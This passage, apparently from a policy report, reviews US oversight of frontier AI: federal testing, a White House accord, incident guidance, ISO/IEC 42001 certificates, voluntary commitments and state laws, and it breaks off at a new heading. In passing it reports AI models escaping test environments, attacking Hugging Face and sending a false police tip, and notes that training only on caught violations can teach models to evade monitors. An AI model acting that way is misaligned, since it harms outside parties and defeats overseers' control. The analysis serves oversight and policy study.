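The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Anthropic's models. Transformer attributes it to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. The centre's director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. Their results appear to have had little effect on the decision.

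There is no well-documented public case of a developer retraining, restricting or delaying a model because of the centre's tests. Developers may have made such changes without announcing them, and since June the centre has published no assessments that might reveal them. Anyone who claims that the testing works would need at least one example, but critics can't show that it has had no effect.

The compulsory measures could also affect whether developers cooperate with voluntary ones, a question the Congressional Research Service suggests Congress might consider. A developer that fears a sudden block has a reason to involve officials early and reassure them, but it might also worry that a frank test would give officials grounds for a block. The motive to reassure officials is probably stronger for a model the company plans to release, since the public will soon discover what the model can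 do anyway. For a model the company plans to keep in-house, secrecy is easier and cooperation brings fewer rewards.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a broader promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Its contents resemble the commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023.

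Each company agreed to four layers of control, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure the models don't break into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

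The accord goes further than the testing agreements in that it covers training, so its controls should apply even to a model the company never sells. The board committee could also matter, because directors would hear directly from the auditors instead of relying on executives who may be eager to launch.

The accord shares a weakness with ISO/IEC 42001, because auditors check whether controls operate "as intended" but the company decides what it intends. If a developer plans for its monitoring to catch 60 per cent of its models' attempts to break into other systems, and it does, an auditor could report that the monitoring works as intended even though it misses 40 per cent of attempts.

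Business Standard notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The signatories will meet to develop standards and best practices, so the companies under audit will largely write the criteria. None of the four commitments requires them to publish an audit or specifies a result that should stop a release. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

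### The October guidance on training and testing incidents

The most detailed federal advice came on 16 October, when NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. Over the summer, several developers had admitted that their models had escaped from test environments. In July, for example, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools.

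National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Agents carry out a series of actions without waiting for instructions at each step. CISA singled out agents that are not yet deployed and have reduced safeguards, as well as other high-risk systems that the public can't use, in a statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The guidance therefore covers the period when a frontier developer has no customers to answer to.

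The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach the limits its operator set, such as making an unauthorised payment. Unlike in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where somebody attacks a computer system, the AI system itself is the source of the trouble, so a payment that an outsider tricked the agent into making would not count. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

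The ten practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | What the agencies ask organisations to do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Assess the risks before a training run or test starts, rehearse the response, and have independent outside auditors examine the controls |
| Detect | Define what each agent may do, watch for departures, and check that the monitoring itself works |
| Respond | Stop the agents involved, pause similar ones, preserve the evidence, and have people verify the main facts |
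| Recover | Confirm that the stronger controls work before restarting, record the remaining risk, and write a report on the incident |
| Report | Tell the outside parties affected, meet any legal reporting duties, share further details with CAISSI and the NSA, and inform the public where appropriate |

Under the October practices, senior leaders should let work start or resume only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. As in the NIST framework, the company decides how much risk is satisfactory, and one assessment can cover several training runs. But the October practices are more demanding than the framework in that they specify when work should stop and what has to happen before it restarts.

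Following the guidance could be expensive. Suppose a training run uses 50,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. A one-week pause would leave about $17 million of computing capacity idle, unless the developer found other work for the chips.

The agencies advise developers who train a model after an incident to do so in a way that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect in future. For instance, if a developer penalises a model only when its monitors catch it breaking a rule, the model may learn to avoid the monitors. This advice is unusually close to a recommendation about training methods, and it should interest developers whether or not they care about complying.

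TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, argues that the guidance neglects the organisations that agents harm. He counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. His company sells security services, and the agencies do ask developers to notify victims. His examples of delay are more persuasive than his general complaint. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. Because the guidance is voluntary, victims cannot use it to require faster action.

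According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, published in November, NIST plans to revise its general guide to cybersecurity incidents and may add a section on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions by AI systems. These plans do not include a duty to report.

### Who would do the testing?

CAISI's budget is so small that it would struggle to keep up even if every developer cooperated fully. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), reported on 8 November that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer estimated in July that the share was just over a sixth. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received the same amount in fiscal 2026 as in each of the two years before, even though its work had grown.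 A House bill would double that amount.

If one specialist cost $400,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, the centre's whole budget would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the centre could use more resources, and that people with the right skills can easily earn more in the private sector.

Testing is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods look only at an agent's final answer. If an agent has to book a flight, for example, testers check only that it booked the right one. To find out whether it did something harmful along the way, they have to examine every step it took, which takes far more work for each test.

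The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reports that this was partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Fall replaced him and resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. In November the centre still had no permanent director and had not resumed publishing its research.

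Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others hope the arrangement will bring the centre more prominence and money. The hopeful view has some merit, because the events of the summer suggest that the White House was making decisions about releases, and test results can influence only decision-makers who see them. But as long as the centre publishes nothing, nobody outside the government can tell whether a reassuring result came from the testers or from the officials above them.

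## Do developers that adopt voluntary standards change what they do?

Several frontier developers claim ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and nearly all the large ones have made safety promises to a government. It is harder to find out whether any of them trained, tested or released a model differently as a result, because companies publish their commitments more readily than their internal decisions. Researchers have tried to measure the effect by scoring what companies disclose. The evidence from older industries is better, because US regulators collected pollution data from thousands of factories whether or not the owners had joined a voluntary scheme.

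### Which developers hold certificates?

Amazon's cloud division announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 and was the first major cloud provider to do so, according to Patil (*AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*). Google announced its certificate a month later (Manfra, 2024, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*). Anthropic followed on 13 January 2025, calling itself one of the first frontier labs to be certified (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI lists the standard among its accreditations in *Security & privacy* but gives no start date.

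| Company | What the company says is covered | Does that include training? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Four cloud services: Bedrock (access to AI models), Q Business (an office assistant), Textract (reading documents) and Transcribe (speech to text) | Amazon names only services it sells |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Google names only products, and not Google DeepMind, which trains Gemini |
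| Anthropic | Its AI management system; it lists the certificate with its commercial products | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI "products and models", as an AI producer and AI provider | Probably, at least for models it sells |

Companies that apply ISO 42001 must state their role, according to Schellman's *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024), a guide from the audit firm that certified Anthropic. A provider offers products that use AI, while a producer designs, builds and tests the AI itself, which includes training models. OpenAI claims both roles, so its management system should cover at least some of the work of building models. But the system may not cover a model that OpenAI keeps for its own researchers, because that is neither a consumer nor a business product.

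OpenAI's other compliance pages make its position less clear. Its *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the audits that cover each product but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. Its *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO certificates but not this one. These omissions may only reflect untidy web pages. Still, a customer would have to ask whether an outside auditor had looked at OpenAI's training.

Anthropic's case is similar. It lists the certificate in a help article about Claude for Work and its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. This suggests that the certificate is scoped to products, but only the certificate itself defines its scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard but doesn't state the certificate's scope.

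Schellman offers a reason why certificates cluster around products. In its experience, organisations generally certify their customer-facing systems because customers are usually the ones who ask for the certificate, though a company can certify other systems too. Cihon's argument about market pressure would predict this pattern.

Companies can choose to certify the work of building models. *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* (Gauthier and Leist) describes a certificate for the management system behind IBM's Granite language models. Schellman also audited this system. Granite models are made for business use and are not at the frontier, so IBM risked less than a frontier developer would by opening that work to auditors. But its example makes it difficult for a frontier developer to argue that the standard suits only finished products.

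None of this shows that certification changed what the companies do. In its announcement, Anthropic names no practice that it started or dropped to earn the certificate, and says the certificate "builds on our existing work". Amazon's auditors had no findings at the yearly check in November 2025, but a company with undemanding rules of its own could get the same result.

Even less is known about who follows the NIST framework, which has no certification, although a company can have an outsider assess its work. Google Cloud published an assessment in which Coalfire, an outside firm, compared Google Cloud's AI work with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 and called it "mature". The assessment also included a comment that Google had clearly been working on responsible AI for a long time. If so, the assessment is better evidence of what Google was already doing than of NIST's influence.

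### Scores against the White House commitments

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

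OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent. Apple scored 13 per cent, and the remaining companies scored between 37 and 53 per cent. The average was 53 per cent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero here, and none earned full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure fits the scores they report for individual companies. Only Anthropic published evidence of a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

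Rewards for outsiders who report flaws scored second lowest, at 34 per cent, with eight companies on zero. This is odd, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it, so a company that runs one has good reason to advertise it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute. They were also the only companies to show that their adversarial testing covered every risk named in the commitments.

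A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, but the company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a developer has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft in detail. Other scores are too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Wang and colleagues also credited any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

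The more serious difficulty is that the study can't show how much signing changed any company's behaviour, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places. The early signatories had two months longer to publish evidence, but both groups had at least 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores mostly reflect how the companies differed in 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can separate new behaviour from old.

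### Scores against the Seoul commitments

The commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Twelve companies have published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so before the summit, and the other nine did so afterwards.

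Nine companies produced a document that they had not produced before, soon after promising to. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the White House scores. Some might have done it anyway, since customers and rivals were also interested in the subject, but most of the documents appeared around the promised deadline. The effect was on the companies behind the leaders, much as Cihon reported for ISO 14001.

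In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate. Nearly all also failed to specify a capability threshold at which they would pause development, although pausing was the part of the Seoul promise that would have cost them the most to keep.

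Those grades measure only the written frameworks, and a company could behave carefully under a weak framework or ignore a strong one. The grades do show that most of these companies have made few commitments an outsider could hold them to.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic had made the clearest promise of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with extra filters against help with biological and chemical weapons and tighter security for the model's weights, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the policy's threshold for requiring them. This is among the best examples of a voluntary document changing how a frontier model was released, although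 Anthropic wrote the document itself, without a standards body.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company replaced the fixed commitment with a promise of Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety goals, and regular Risk Reports on its models.

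Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stops training while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training wouldn't have helped anyone. Anthropic also argued that tests of dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results, that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

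Critics replied that a promise to stop matters mainly when stopping is expensive. Transformer headlined its account "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had seen a draft and liked its emphasis on public reporting. But he told TIME he worried that, without the old fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment to set off an alarm.

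Anthropic's reasoning about competition is hard to dismiss, but it applies to every developer. Suppose three companies have models within two months of each other and all adopt the new rule. None has a significant lead, so none has to pause, however dangerous the next model looks. The rule would bind only a company that was well ahead, which is the one that could most easily wait. A law or an agreement that covered all three would remove the problem. Anthropic more or less concedes that a voluntary policy can't, because it separates its own plans from its advice to the industry.

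The rewrite also illustrates how little certification protects a safety promise. Anthropic dropped the pledge 13 months after announcing its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the auditors had little ground to object because the standard leaves risk criteria to the company. Ziosi and colleagues report that under the 2025 version of the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive judged whether safeguards were sufficient and shared plans with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. These are serious internal checks, but nobody outside the company had to agree to the decisions.

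### Evidence from chemical plants and ISO 14001

The chemical industry went through something similar after December 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme of management practices covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and transport. Companies had to sign up to remain members. For its first decade or so, the programme had no outside audits, and the association did not publicly punish members that ignored it.

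King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. US factories must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the government each year, so data were available for both members and non-members. King and Lenox weighted each release by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business from 1987 to 1996. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and if anything improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

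Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found a worse outcome in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which used data up to 2001 to compare members' plants with statistically similar plants outside the programme. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 per cent on average, at a time when pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year. The reason is unclear, but membership may have reassured regulators and neighbours, who then put less pressure on the plants.

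ISO 14001 did better in some studies. Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined more than 3,700 US facilities in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* and found that certified facilities complied better with government air-pollution rules. In a companion article the same year, *Covenants with Weak Swords*, they studied more than 3,000 facilities classed as major sources under the Clean Air Act and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than uncertified ones.

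Careful plants are more likely to certify, so Potoski and Prakash controlled for each plant's earlier emissions and compliance record and tried to model the decision to join. The difference between certified and uncertified plants remained, but such corrections rest on assumptions that nobody can fully check. Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues found mixed results across the literature, and Potoski and Prakash's are among the more favourable.

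Boiral's earlier fieldwork at nine certified organisations in Canada, published as *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), shows what the less favourable cases look like from inside. He found a good deal of ceremonial compliance, in which organisations kept up procedures and paperwork to appear to conform while daily work went on much as before. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it establishes that a company can pass its audits this way.

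### Does outside audit explain the difference?

Unlike early Responsible Care, ISO 14001 had auditors. A chemical company could join Responsible Care, do nothing, and keep the same standing as one that rebuilt its plants. A factory that did nothing after earning its ISO 14001 certificate would face an auditor within a year and could, in principle, lose the certificate. Because factories could fail an audit, customers had a reason to value the certificate, and that gave companies a reason to meet the standard.

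Potoski and Prakash called ISO 14001 a scheme with a "weak sword" because its monitoring and penalties are mild, and they credited much of its effect to its good reputation with outsiders. The two schemes also differed in who joined. Responsible Care included every member of the association, even reluctant ones, while factories chose individually to join ISO 14001. A scheme made up of volunteers will look better even if its audits have no effect. Outside audit is therefore a plausible explanation, but the studies don't separate its effect from those of reputation and voluntary membership.

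If auditing matters, ISO/IEC 42001 has an advantage over the White House and Seoul commitments, neither of which had an auditor. But there are reasons to expect a smaller effect on frontier developers than on factories.

An ISO 14001 certificate normally covers the site that produces the pollution, but a certificate for an AI product can leave out the place where the developer creates the danger. Potoski and Prakash's clearest result also concerned compliance with the law. The management system helped plants stay within Clean Air Act limits that government inspectors already enforced, whereas a frontier developer's management system mostly helps it stay within limits it wrote itself.

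Measurement is a further obstacle. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law made every large plant report its emissions in the same units. Frontier developers have no equivalent, so an outsider can't compare how much risk certified and uncertified companies create. There are also very few developers. If three of six certified and exactly three of the six later tightened their testing, there would be a one in twenty chance that they were the same three by coincidence, and six companies can't produce a clearer result than that. Studies of the kind that settled the argument about Responsible Care will probably never be possible for frontier AI, and the evidence will have to come from particular decisions, such as a delayed launch that a company can trace to an auditor's finding.

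Embedded assessments, a newer kind of audit, might supply such cases. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced the first phase of its programme, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, organisations that study AI models, work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the assessments as independent evaluations of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, which an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor normally leaves the company to test itself. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest, conversations with employees, disputes and publication. These matter because an assessor that depends on a developer's goodwill may soften its findings.

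Like the rest, the arrangement is voluntary, and it comes close to the outside check that OpenAI promised in the White House accord. OpenAI has given these assessors access to its models that no certifier is known to have. Whether they change a release depends on how the company responds when one of them first reports a problem that would be expensive to fix.

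## How do voluntary standards gain legal force in the United States?

A voluntary standard has no legal force until a legislature or court attaches a consequence to it. Some state laws require companies to follow a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Others offer a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it followed a named standard. California and New York require developers to disclose how they use standards but let them choose which ones. Even without an AI statute, a court can let a jury treat a standard as evidence of what a reasonably careful company would have done.

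The laws that name the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 mostly concern ordinary business uses of AI, while the laws written for frontier developers don't name any standard.

### Colorado's requirement and its repeal

Colorado came closest to making the two documents compulsory. Its *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) targeted unlawful discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or health care. It required "deployers", the companies that use such systems, to run a risk management programme. The programme had to be reasonable given the latest NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable recognised framework, as well as the company's size and the sensitivity of its data.

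Developers had separate duties to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, give deployers documents about their systems, and tell the attorney general about discrimination risks they discovered. The act did not require them to follow NIST or ISO frameworks. However, according to *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's review for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, both developers and deployers could cite compliance with such frameworks as a defence if the attorney general sued. Even so, the act would have affected a general model mainly when somebody built it into a product such as a hiring tool.

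None of this took effect. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, challenged it. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May.

Colorado's replacement law drops the safe harbour for companies that follow NIST or ISO/IEC 42001, the National Law Review reports. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), developers must instead give business customers a description of a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must notify the people affected and, after an unfavourable decision, offer them a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The law exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets it for decisions of this kind and its usage policy forbids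 them, so a frontier developer can keep its chatbot outside the law with a clause in its terms of use. These duties begin on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Among the enacted laws that Fryc reviews, Montana's is the clearest remaining requirement. It requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to adopt a risk management framework that considers outside standards. Like Colorado's law, it regulates the company using the AI.

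### The safe harbour in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* applies to both developers and deployers, but it prohibits only a few deliberate acts. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the aim of inciting people to hurt themselves, hurt others or commit crimes. The act also forbids certain sexual content and systems built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully.

The Texas law refers to NIST in its defences. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. It also escapes liability if it learns of the violation from a user's complaint, from its own testing or by following state guidelines, and none of these routes requires it to follow a framework. The provision is therefore narrower than Fryc's description of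 it as a defence for companies that comply with NIST, because the company must also have discovered the violation in one of these ways, and compliance with NIST matters only if it did so by internal review.

This adds little for a frontier developer, as the hacking model from the earlier worked example shows. The developer of that model violates the Texas act only if it built the model to encourage crime. If it did, the attorney general would have to give it 60 days to fix the problem before suing. Penalties for a violation that can't be fixed run from $80,000 to $200,000, and the attorney general can't collect any penalty for a system that nobody has deployed. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

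The Texas legislature referred to the "most recent version" of the profile, so NIST can change what the defence requires without another vote by lawmakers. If NIST removed its advice on cyberattacks, for example, a company could ignore that subject and still claim the defence.

A safe harbour would matter more if it covered lawsuits by injured people. Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect developers from some product liability claims if they tested and audited their systems in line with industry best practice and filed a data sheet, including adversarial test results, with the attorney general. A frontier developer might change its testing to get that protection. Or its current tests might already count as best practice, since the largest developers do much to define it.

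### Disclosure in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they approach ten matters, including "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The statute doesn't name a standard or set a minimum, so a developer that wrote "we have reviewed the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 and use the parts that suit our work" would probably meet this duty.

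The statute's requirements are stricter after publication. A large developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer writes in its framework that its training group will operate under ISO/IEC 42001, the state can enforce that voluntary standard against it.

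If the developer's framework requires the hacking model to be kept in isolation and a manager gives it to the company's engineers anyway, the developer has broken the law, even though it has sold nothing. If the framework leaves the decision to senior management, they can legally approve the same use. So the statute gives developers a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague.

The maximum penalty is modest too. The one-week pause in the earlier example left about $17 million of computing capacity idle, so a developer that cared only about money would rather pay a single $1 million penalty than stop. The deterrent would be stronger if the attorney general alleged many violations or a public lawsuit drove away customers and staff.

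SB 53 may have more effect by making breaches easier to discover. It protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These employees might see how a company uses an unreleased model, which outside auditors rarely do.

A developer can also rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Under this rule, a company could withdraw a promise to pause training, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it published its reasons.

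SB 53 also offers one way to make voluntary federal guidance enforceable. Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The office may designate a federal guidance document with reporting rules at least as strict, and a developer may then choose to follow that document instead. A developer that does so violates SB 53 if it fails to meet the guidance. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA could be designated only if its reporting practices were strict enough.

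New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, works in much the same way. According to Fryc, developers must describe how they "handle" outside standards. They must also report incidents within 72 hours, sooner than California requires. But legislators removed the whistleblower protections from the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

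It is unclear which companies cross the computing threshold in these laws. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. On that count, the California law, SB 53, would have covered only xAI and OpenAI. But companies rarely publish how much computing they used, so the estimates could easily miss models. CSIS gives January 2027 as the starting date for SB 53, but in the statute that date applies only to reports by state agencies. New California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after they pass, which would be January 2026.

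Both laws mostly require what the leading companies were already doing. California's legislators found in the act that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. CSIS observes that the more modest state bills, which mirrored industry practice, became law while the most demanding ones failed. In 2024, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The laws may still help by preventing a leading company from quietly abandoning its framework and by making slower companies write one.

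### What would an auditor measure against?

Some legislators wanted outside auditors to check what developers report about themselves. Auditors need a standard to judge a company against, and no recognised standard defines how much hacking ability or help with biological weapons is too much for a frontier model.

| Law or bill | Outside check on the developer | What the checker would measure against |
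|---|---|---|
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | Annual audits from 2030 | The developer's own safety protocols |
| SB 53, as enacted | Optional; the developer describes its use of outside assessors | The developer's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used one | Mainly the developer's own framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mandatory outside evaluation | Probably the developer's own protocol, plus the evaluator's judgement |
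| California SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | Voluntary certification by approved private bodies | A plan that each private body writes and the attorney general approves |
| California AB 1405, as proposed in 2025 | None of its own; it regulates AI auditors | Rules of conduct for the auditors, with no test for the model |

According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the SB 53 draft set a long delay before audits would begin so that the young AI auditing industry had time to grow. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the final vote, as well as a similar one from the RAISE Act, after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

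Illinois kept its requirement for outside evaluation in SB 315, which CSIS listed as recently approved in mid-2026. Among the approved state laws CSIS compares, only SB 315 makes outside evaluation compulsory, and it also places duties on the evaluators. An outside evaluator could test the model directly and might find a danger that the company missed, so SB 315 is the most likely of these laws to produce new information about a frontier model.

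It is less clear what should follow from such a finding. Suppose one developer's protocol blocks release if a model completes more than 5 per cent of simulated attacks, and another's allows up to 50 per cent. Both models score 30 per cent. An evaluator working only from the protocols would fail the more cautious developer and pass the other. Evaluators could avoid this by publishing and explaining the scores, so that customers or officials could compare the models.

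Under SB 813, a 2025 California bill, the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The certifiers would have written the technical requirements, so they could have updated them much faster than an international committee can. But developers would have chosen and presumably paid their certifier, which would have given certifiers a reason to be lenient. The attorney general would also have needed enough expertise to reject weak plans from prospective certifiers.

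AB 1405 addressed the auditors' independence by proposing that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public be able to report misconduct. Such rules could make an auditor more honest about whether a company followed its framework, but they couldn't help the auditor judge whether the framework was strict enough.

### Standards as evidence in court

Someone harmed by an AI system can sue the developer for negligence, claiming that it failed to take reasonable care. A published standard can help the court decide what a careful developer would have done. Unlike under the European presumption of conformity, a judge or jury decides in each case how much weight the standard deserves.

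American courts have for decades accepted voluntary standards on subjects other than AI as evidence of the standard of care. Fryc cites *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), a case about a child hurt on school playground equipment. The South Carolina appeals court described evidence of industry standards, which in this case included voluntary federal guidelines on playground safety, as often "highly probative". In *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012), a federal court in Florida held that advisory guidelines are admissible evidence of the standard of care but not conclusive.

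Standards also matter in product defect cases, where the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. Most states let either side cite industry standards, though a minority don't. Families suing chatbot companies have begun to bring defect claims, as in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

Fryc goes further and writes that courts are already using frameworks such as NIST's to define reasonable care in AI cases, but his examples don't establish this. The decisions he cites on industry standards concern subjects such as vehicles and playgrounds, and nearly all predate the NIST framework. *Garcia* is recent, but he cites it only for the theory that an AI system can be a defective product. No well-known American decision has settled a developer's liability based on whether it followed a voluntary AI standard.

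If such a case arises, the developer could use the standard to show that it had tested, documented and approved its model as NIST recommends, and the plaintiff could use it to show that the developer had skipped a recommended step. A developer that tolerated high risk could still produce a complete set of records.

Those records can also count against the company that wrote them. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), the company had followed industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned people. That knowledge counted against it when the Tennessee courts considered punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim. In the worked example, the signed approval for the hacking model would be one of the first documents a victim's lawyer requested.

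A negligence suit depends less than the other legal routes on whether the developer has sold anything. If a test model escaped and damaged another company's network, that company could sue without having been a customer. Its lawyers could cite the October guidance on control incidents as evidence of what careful developers do. The company would still have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the damage, and judges might give little weight to advice that the industry had hardly begun to follow. Because a lawsuit comes after the harm, it influences training and testing only if developers expect to lose one.

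### Federal moves to override state laws

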